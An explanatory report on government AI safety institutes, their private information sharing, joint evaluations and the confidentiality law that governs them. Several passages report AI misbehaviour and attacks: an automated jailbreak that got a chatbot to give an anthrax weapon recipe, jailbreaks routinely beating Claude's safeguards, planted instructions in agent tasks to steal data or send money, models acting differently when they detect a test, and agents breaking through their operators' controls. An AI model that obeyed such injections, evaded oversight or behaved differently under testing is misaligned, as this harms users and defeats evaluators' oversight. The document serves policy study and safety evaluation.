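# Private information sharing between government AI safety institutes, and its trade-offs with public reporting

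## What are AI safety institutes, and what is a private channel between them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries besides Britain, including the United States, now have one. The institutes' researchers try to find out what a terrorist or hacker could do with a model, and what happens when it acts against its maker's intentions. They often do this before the public can use the model. They report problems to the company that built the model. Some findings also go to other parts of government or to an institute in an allied country, and some reach the public.

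A private channel lets developers, institutes and governments share information without the public seeing it. Public reporting means publishing evaluation results, risk assessments or incident reports.

### What the institutes test

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. In the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, the frontier included models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives this pace of change as a reason to have a dedicated body, because existing agencies can deal with AI in their own sectors but keeping up with the newest models is a job in itself.

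An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs all three kinds, according to a 2026 New York Times profile. To measure capability, its staff had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. To assess behaviour, they study whether a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result.

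They test safeguards by trying to get past them, as an attacker would. In one session, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. An input that gets a model past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. This is a small example of selective disclosure, which means publishing results and methods while holding back details that could help an attacker or spoil the test.

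Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. A developer that learns of a weakness at this stage can fix it before anyone outside the company exploits it.

### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the British institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a government taskforce that had spent a few months building a team to evaluate frontier models. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was to test models before and after release and examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

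Published figures for the institute's funding vary, probably because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, put the annual budget at about £66 million and mentioned a £240 million government grant in 2025. The New York Times reported total backing of £360 million and about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

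The American institute has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI. He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Within weeks US CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. US CAISI is still the clearest short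 name for the institute in any period.

The latest renaming did not change the center's tasks. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". US CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty is unusual for a body that also works with foreign testers.

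US CAISI does all this on only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Araujo and colleagues found the same budget in 2024, when the institute had around a dozen staff. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that US CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior US CAISI officials would move there.

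The institute's legal basis is also weak. It took until June 2026 for a House committee to advance a bill to put the institute into law and authorise its funding, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Large developers had asked Congress for such a law as early as 2024.

### What they cannot do

Neither institute is a regulator. Araujo and colleagues define the first institutes partly by their lack of regulatory powers, along with their technical staff and clear focus on the safety of advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build their top models, according to The New York Times, and mostly learn about a model by using it.

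The American position is similar. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out reading that framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In November 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make such reviews mandatory, but developers would give their models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, rather than to US CAISI.

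The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office does the work of a safety institute but is also a regulator that can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

Elsewhere, an institute sees a model before release because the developer agreed to show it, and that access can lapse. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The following month, however, a British minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

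### Where the information goes

Information about a model's risks moves in three directions, and the rules differ for each.

The developer first gives an institute access to a model and perhaps some account of its own tests. The institute then sends back its findings. When British testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, the usual procedure was for the company to hear about the problem, try to fix it and report back. This normally happens in private, under agreements between the institute and each company.

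Accident reports can take the same route. In October 2026 US CAISI and two other American agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's controls. The agencies invited developers to share details of such incidents, and of near misses, with US CAISI and the NSA. They gave the public slightly lower priority, recommending that developers inform it as early as feasible but only "where appropriate" (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

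The second flow, between institutes, is the private channel that matters most here. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on close collaboration in April 2024, and Britain has partnerships with Canada and others. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Britain and the United States planned to run joint tests, exchange staff and share information about AI capabilities and risks under their arrangement. According to the essay, the channel is private because facts about what a model can do are often commercially sensitive and can bear on national security, and each government wants assurance that the other will protect them.

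The information an institute holds may, in a sense, belong to someone else. If UK AISI tells an ally something it learned from a developer in confidence, this is called onward sharing. One way to regulate onward sharing is originator control, a rule that whoever supplied the information must consent before anyone passes it on. Under such a rule, a company could have a say in what one government tells another.

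The third flow goes from developers and institutes to the public. Both institutes publish voluntarily. UK AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. US CAISI has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November 2026, and Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely, since later that month it requested comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the draft offers guidance on how to test, not test results. (Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do.)

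Neither institute has a general duty to publish its findings, and no duty to publish applies to the first two flows. When Britain announced its institute, it said the findings would be available around the world, but this was a statement of intent. Lutnick's task list for US CAISI includes evaluations, agreements and guidelines, but no instruction to release results. The legal duties to publish that do exist apply to developers, under the laws of some jurisdictions, and cover what the companies say about their own models.

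### The Network

Governments soon wanted to cooperate in groups larger than two. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of them signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) quotes the statement's wording, under which cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing resources and relevant information, and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations. The signatories set no specific goals or mechanisms, and the statement allowed private exchange without requiring it.

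The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked likely to join, but Kenya became the tenth member instead. China is not a member.

The ten members differ in legal powers and technical staff. The EU's AI Office can require developers to provide information that most of the others can only request, and some members have far fewer people able to test a frontier model. The OECD essay lists both differences among the obstacles to sharing. The members' names are also easy to confuse. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute goes by CAISI, an acronym the American body also used for more than a year, and the American body's new acronym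 differs by only one letter.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out "safety", and the work narrowed to the science of evaluation. The purpose was partly political for the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

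Britain coordinates the Network in 2026 and is tasked with turning the members' shared lessons into more detailed guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members had agreed on by early that year. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. This standard covers how to write a report but doesn't require members to write one. One question still open was what evaluators should share and what they should not, because an open account of a test can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

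At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a private letter from UK AISI's two directors briefing him on the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He asked the institute to publish it (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand*), and it appeared on the institute's website on 30 November. If he had kept it private, the public would have had no right to know it existed until someone asked the right question. The case raises the question of who learns what about a model's risks, and who decides.

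## What do the institutes exchange with one another?

The institutes share testing software and methods, test questions, results on released models, results on unreleased models, and perhaps access to the unreleased models themselves. This list runs roughly from least to most sensitive, and there is less public evidence for the more sensitive items. Anyone can download much of the software, but the evidence on unreleased models consists mainly of one sentence in a company document and two joint evaluations from late 2024.

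### What the agreements promise

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum of understanding that Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024. The two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluation, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", though only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter here because an institute usually sees an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, and that agreement may restrict what the institute can tell an ally.

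Britain's arrangements with other countries are looser. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) commits the two countries to "creating pathways for the sharing of expertise" on testing, and to regularly exchanging information about their work on safety standards. Under the most concrete clause, UK AISI is to share its priority access to computing power at a British research facility with the Canadian institute for their joint work.

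In November 2024 Britain signed a memorandum with Singapore. A press release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), lists information sharing as one of four areas of cooperation but describes it only as more "knowledge exchange" between the institutes. It also mentions "frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights", so the two governments evidently saw a need for rules, but the release doesn't set them out.

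Singapore made a similar arrangement with the EU's AI Office. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, the two sides will share "information and best practices on aspects of AI safety", possibly also with universities, think tanks and companies. Their openness to sharing this widely suggests that they mostly had non-sensitive material in mind.

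The most recent of these agreements dates from May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its institute. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia and Britain aim to "share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks". The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions sharing research findings and possibly exchanging staff.

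These are all stated aims. None of the published accounts of Britain's four agreements mentions results on unreleased models or gives a timetable for sending anything.

### Software, methods and test sets

Institutes have little reason to keep ordinary testing software secret. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation platform, as open source. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, and records each step. Singapore has a comparable platform called Moonshot.

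Some of this code has moved between countries more than once. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford University researchers compiled from competitions. US AISI, since renamed US CAISI, adapted it to run with agents based on Britain's Inspect (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In 2025, British, European and Australian testers used an American version of Cybench in their own joint test (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

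Test questions are riskier to share. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, the model's score will overstate its abilities. Questions about hacking or pathogens can also teach readers something harmful. Institutes still exchange some. For the Network's second joint test, France supplied an internal cybersecurity benchmark of 13,000 prompts and Britain ran it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third.

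It is less clear whether the institutes share their most sensitive tests. In late 2024, UK AISI used 32 privately developed hacking challenges on two unreleased models that it tested alongside US CAISI. In the published summaries, only UK AISI's results draw on these challenges, while US CAISI relied on public test sets in every domain. UK AISI may have shown US CAISI the challenges, but the summaries don't mention it.

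### Results on released models

Institutes risk little by sharing test results on models that are already available, because any competent tester can produce such results. The Network's members have shared results of this kind in three joint tests.

In the first joint test, a pilot in October and November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Their experts met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported each institute's scores separately, which makes the pilot unusually informative about what happens when several governments run the same test.

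One benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore scored 89.9%, while the United States scored 96.4% and Britain 94.8%. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and that they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after debugging.

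On the reading-comprehension benchmark, the institutes deliberately chose different approaches. The benchmark includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model makes something up. US CAISI asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore gave four examples and basic instructions and got 77.5. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answer that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that it captures). So the same model scored more than nine points higher in the US test than in the British one. An institute that receives only a score from an ally can't tell how much of it is due to the model. It also needs the prompts and settings, and preferably the logs.

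Only the United States ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The Network's second joint test, presented in Paris in February 2025, focused on how models perform in different languages. Members translated or checked questions in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, and put them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and members with speakers of each language then reviewed the answers by hand. The reviewers disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the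 results, but the Paris report has no figures for the difference.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand on Mistral Large. It ran Cybench in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges in each language, for a total of 800 runs. France's benchmark, also with ten attempts per prompt, took 130,000 runs. The Paris report gives these totals but no success rates. It mostly covers what the members learned from working together, such as that agreeing on prompts and using Inspect from the start saved them much of the reconciling they had needed after the pilot.

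The third test, in July 2025, was about agents and had two strands. In the first, Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to avoid real-world harm. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as creating a fake identity. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to steal data or send someone money. Still others had a less obvious trap, such as a password in one of a batch of tweets the agent had to post.

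The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Not all failures were dangerous acts, because an agent also failed if it refused or botched a harmless request. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Seah and colleagues also warn that the results come from a single run per model and language.

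Two models acted as judges. Human reviewers disagreed with one in 15% to 36% of cases and with the other in 23% to 41%, and the judges were usually more lenient than the humans. France tried a different set of instructions for the judge, while South Korea tried agents of different sizes and varied the randomness of their output. Larger models generally passed more tasks, with one unexplained exception.

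In the other strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-source models on hacking challenges from Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, and then each changed different settings to see what affected the success rate. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Taking away one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Doubling one model's allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) barely helped, even though it had used up the original allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The model was probably repeating steps without making progress.

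The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's contribution to this strand as technical expertise. The AI Office can also penalize developers, so a company might be warier of a joint test that includes it than of one among institutes with no legal powers.

The United States, which had co-led the pilot, did less in the second test and took no part in the third. The Paris report credits American staff with input and analysis on the cybersecurity strand, but not with running any tests. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not include the United States in its list of participants. For the third test, the United States is missing from both Seah and colleagues' list of nine participants and the list in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations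 across domains* (2025). Its only visible contribution was the Cybench code. The Trump administration took office between the pilot and the Paris meeting, which may explain the change, though the United States remained a member of the Network.

### From joint tests to guidance

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed their first best-practice document. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning independent organisations that test developers' models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test.

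Much of the advice is about how evaluators can avoid misleading themselves. They should set aside two to five questions for experimenting by hand, use perhaps 70–80% of the questions to refine their prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final run, because refining a prompt on the questions used for the final score is likely to overstate what the model can do. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, keep full logs and check automated graders against human judgment. They should look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised a test. Several of these points correspond to problems in the joint tests, such as the differences in settings that had produced Singapore's low maths score and the lenient judges that had scored the agents too highly.

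The document refers readers to a joint paper on log analysis by UK AISI and US CAISI, so the two institutes were still doing technical work together after the American one dropped "safety" from its name.

The document does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out jailbreaking, agents, expert assessment of specialised skills, a model's propensities and uplift studies, which make up most of what UK AISI does with a frontier model before its release. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. It also introduces an essay by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should make public. The essay favours openness with selective disclosure.

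The joint tests were always mainly about method, though the Network has also published less about particular models over time. In the pilot it published scores for a model it named. By July 2025 it was calling the models A to F, and the 2026 document contains no results for any model. Even in the pilot, the members knew that the maths and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about Llama, but used them because they wanted to learn how to run a test together. They did not design any of the three tests to establish whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. If the institutes share such judgements, they do so elsewhere, and probably in pairs.

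### Results on unreleased models

The first documented case of sharing came less than three months after the UK–US memorandum. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version and passed its results on to the American institute under the memorandum. The evidence is a single sentence in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which includes neither the results nor the terms on which they were shared. Anthropic evidently didn't object, since it disclosed the sharing itself, but the addendum doesn't say whether UK AISI needed its permission.

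That autumn the two institutes tested unreleased models together. Anthropic gave both of them access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October, and OpenAI did the same with o1 before its release on 5 December. The companies received findings before release, while the public got a report on Claude four weeks after its release and one on o1 about two weeks after.

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests for the joint evaluations of Claude, but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, according to their technical report (2024). The main scores are below, with the best result among the older comparison models in brackets.

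| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

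In the machine-learning test, 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result. The other rows show the share of tasks solved. o1's score on the apprentice-level challenges is uncertain because the technical report on o1 gives 46%, the same as the best older model, while NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, which would put o1 ten points behind.

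Neither model was a large advance on these measures. The clearest improvement was in hacking, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. The institutes may have underestimated o1, because the early version they received had trouble using tools and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. They called both sets of findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a verdict on whether the models were safe to release.

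NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that most of the publicly known jailbreaks US CAISI tried got past Claude's safeguards. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could also routinely get past them. The institutes did not report a comparable test of o1's safeguards, and the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

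This division of labour covered more ground, but it gave up the cross-check from the pilot, in which three institutes ran the same maths problems and could see that one score was wrong. In the late 2024 evaluations, the American and British hacking tests were different collections that varied in difficulty, so a disagreement between them would have been hard to interpret. Several of the margins are also much smaller than the nine-point gap that different prompts had produced with Llama. For example, Claude scored 32.5% on Cybench and the best older model scored 35%, a difference of one challenge out of 40.

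The biology findings come closest to showing what the institutes share privately. US CAISI published its results. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, Claude mostly did worse than human experts, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1's results were broadly similar to those of the older models. The British institute also had biology findings on both models but chose not to publish them "at this time". Because the two institutes interpreted their findings together, American staff probably saw at least some of the British results, although neither summary confirms this.

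Other US agencies took part in the American tests. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking evaluation of o1 and read transcripts of the model's attempts. Staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. An ally that sends its own results to US CAISI would want to know which other US agencies will read them.

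No public document lists which findings on unreleased models the institutes share with one another. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June 2024 exchange was a one-off or the start of regular sharing, whether allies receive full results or summaries, or whether anyone besides Britain and the United States takes part. The joint reports of late 2024 are evidence of cooperation on two models, but weak evidence of what the institutes share about the far more capable models of 2026.

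### Access to the models themselves

The most sensitive thing an institute could share is access to an unreleased model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists "share model access" among the things the two countries agreed to do, but the UK government's longer summary of the same memorandum does not list it.

The phrase could mean that one institute lets the other use a model that a developer has entrusted to it, or something weaker, such as helping each other get access from developers. Events in late 2024 fit the weaker reading better. Both institutes had access to Claude and o1 at the same time, and they planned to test Claude further "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". Nothing in the published reports suggests that either institute got its access through the other.

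Staff exchanges could partly substitute for sending files abroad. For example, a British official on secondment in Washington might watch a test of an unreleased American model. Britain's agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia all either provide for exchanges or raise the possibility, but the published accounts don't specify what a visiting official may see or take home.

Direct access to models still depends on the developer. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

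## Which agreements and laws keep this information confidential?

Developers show institutes their unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, and most of the terms are secret. Journalists may still be able to get the findings through freedom-of-information laws, which let people request government records. These laws all have exceptions that cover much of what the institutes exchange about unreleased models. The strictest law in this section is not that of the country where most of the information originates.

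### What the American agreements allow

US CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and each company would also research how to measure and reduce risks.

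The best public clue about onward sharing is in the same announcement, where the institute planned to give both companies feedback on the safety of their models "in close collaboration with its partners" at UK AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had reason to expect that British officials would see some of the findings. It is less clear whether US CAISI may share whatever it learns or needs the company's permission each time.

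This cooperation continued after the change of government in Washington. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that US CAISI had worked with the two companies to identify security problems in their systems, and had done the research and evaluations with UK AISI. The companies described the resulting fixes in blog posts. They evidently accepted UK AISI's involvement, at least in work they were willing to publicise.

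Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the 2024 memoranda non-binding. Memoranda of understanding usually are, so Jackson may have inferred this from the name without reading the text. If the memoranda are non-binding, a company would have little basis to sue over a broken promise in them. It might still have a separate nondisclosure agreement, and American officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison regardless of what any memorandum contains.

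In May 2026 US CAISI also reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. The center had also renegotiated the older agreements. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), which suggests that at least these two are still memoranda of understanding. According to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, a Romanian news report, American officials did not explain what had changed or which models they had tested.

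NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives only a general reason for renegotiating the agreements, which was to bring them into line with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It mentions "information-sharing" but not Britain, so it is unclear whether the new agreements keep the 2024 commitment to work with UK AISI.

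According to NIST, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST also says that developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to help build a weapon, a tester learns little about whether it could, and a later jailbreak might get past the refusal. But a copy without safeguards is also the version a thief would most want, and a record of what it did is more sensitive than a record of ordinary use.

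When a company signs with US CAISI, other parts of the US government see the work too. NIST reported that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who specialise in AI and national security. The center's task list also directs it to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence community to develop and run evaluations.

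The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, although US CAISI's role on the same task list is to lead "unclassified evaluations". Presumably other agencies lead the classified ones, or US CAISI takes part without leading them. Classified results are much better protected from public requests than unclassified ones, and US CAISI can't send them to allied testers who lack the right clearance.

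None of the five agreements has been published in full. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that US CAISI was told to take down the announcement shortly after it went up because the White House was still working out its own executive order on AI.

### The White House framework

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days. It does not mention US CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their hacking abilities. Agencies share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

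The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure whenever a developer gives the government access to a covered model. It also includes the standard disclaimer that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need another legal basis for a claim.

The details are in a separate framework, which the administration finished by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, which their developers don't let others download. During the review period, the government would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they also make casual sharing with a foreign institute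 difficult.

It is uncertain whether an ally could become one of the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model after the US government does. When Axios asked, the White House and the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). If foreign governments don't qualify, UK AISI would have to rely on its own arrangements with the companies that develop the models.

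The companies commented on a draft of the rules, but when the White House presented the final version in early August, it did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, the companies were essentially relying on memory.

### Britain's memoranda

Britain has published at least one of its agreements with a developer in full, but it contains little about testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services, science and the wider economy. Under the only item that concerns UK AISI, the institute and Anthropic are to keep studying the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and look for ways to reduce those risks.

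The memorandum doesn't say when UK AISI gets a model, whether the model's safeguards are on, who else in government may see the results, or whether UK AISI may share them with the US government. It states that it is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate contract with enforceable confidentiality terms. Britain's 2024 memorandum with the United States likewise made sharing subject to "contracts", which suggests that such documents exist. Both sides therefore gave up little by publishing this memorandum, because the details of private sharing must be elsewhere.

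### American law

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, to withhold exempt material, the agency has generally also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids the release.

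Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. To classify information, an authorised official must conclude that its disclosure could damage national security, and the subject must fall into a category listed in the president's order on classification. One category is information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, and under the order officials must presume that its unauthorised disclosure would cause damage. US officials can therefore easily classify a note that UK AISI sends them in confidence. Courts can review the decision, but they usually defer to the government on national security.

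Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A nondisclosure clause is useful evidence of that assurance. A developer's account of how its safeguards work would almost certainly qualify as confidential.

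US CAISI's own test results are harder to keep confidential, because the center produces them rather than obtaining them from someone else. A federal appeals court ruled against the Federal Reserve on this reasoning in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), finding that records the central bank had generated about its own loans were not information "obtained from" the borrowers. US CAISI could argue, often correctly, that its results reveal confidential facts about the model. That argument is much weaker for a bare statement that a model failed a test.

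Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or certain other business information without legal authority can get up to a year in prison and must lose their job. The offence covers disclosure "in any manner or to any extent", so even an American tester emailing a developer's secrets to a colleague at UK AISI needs legal authority. The obvious way to avoid breaking the law is to get the developer's consent. The Act also usually prevents officials from choosing to publish records that Exemption 4 covers.

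Congress has allowed test results to be kept confidential under only one type of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement. This is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or other resources for a research project. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory must not disclose confidential business information that it gets from the partner. For up to five years, it may also protect information that the research produces, including by exempting it from FOIA, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the partner. A jailbreak that US CAISI discovered could fit that description well.

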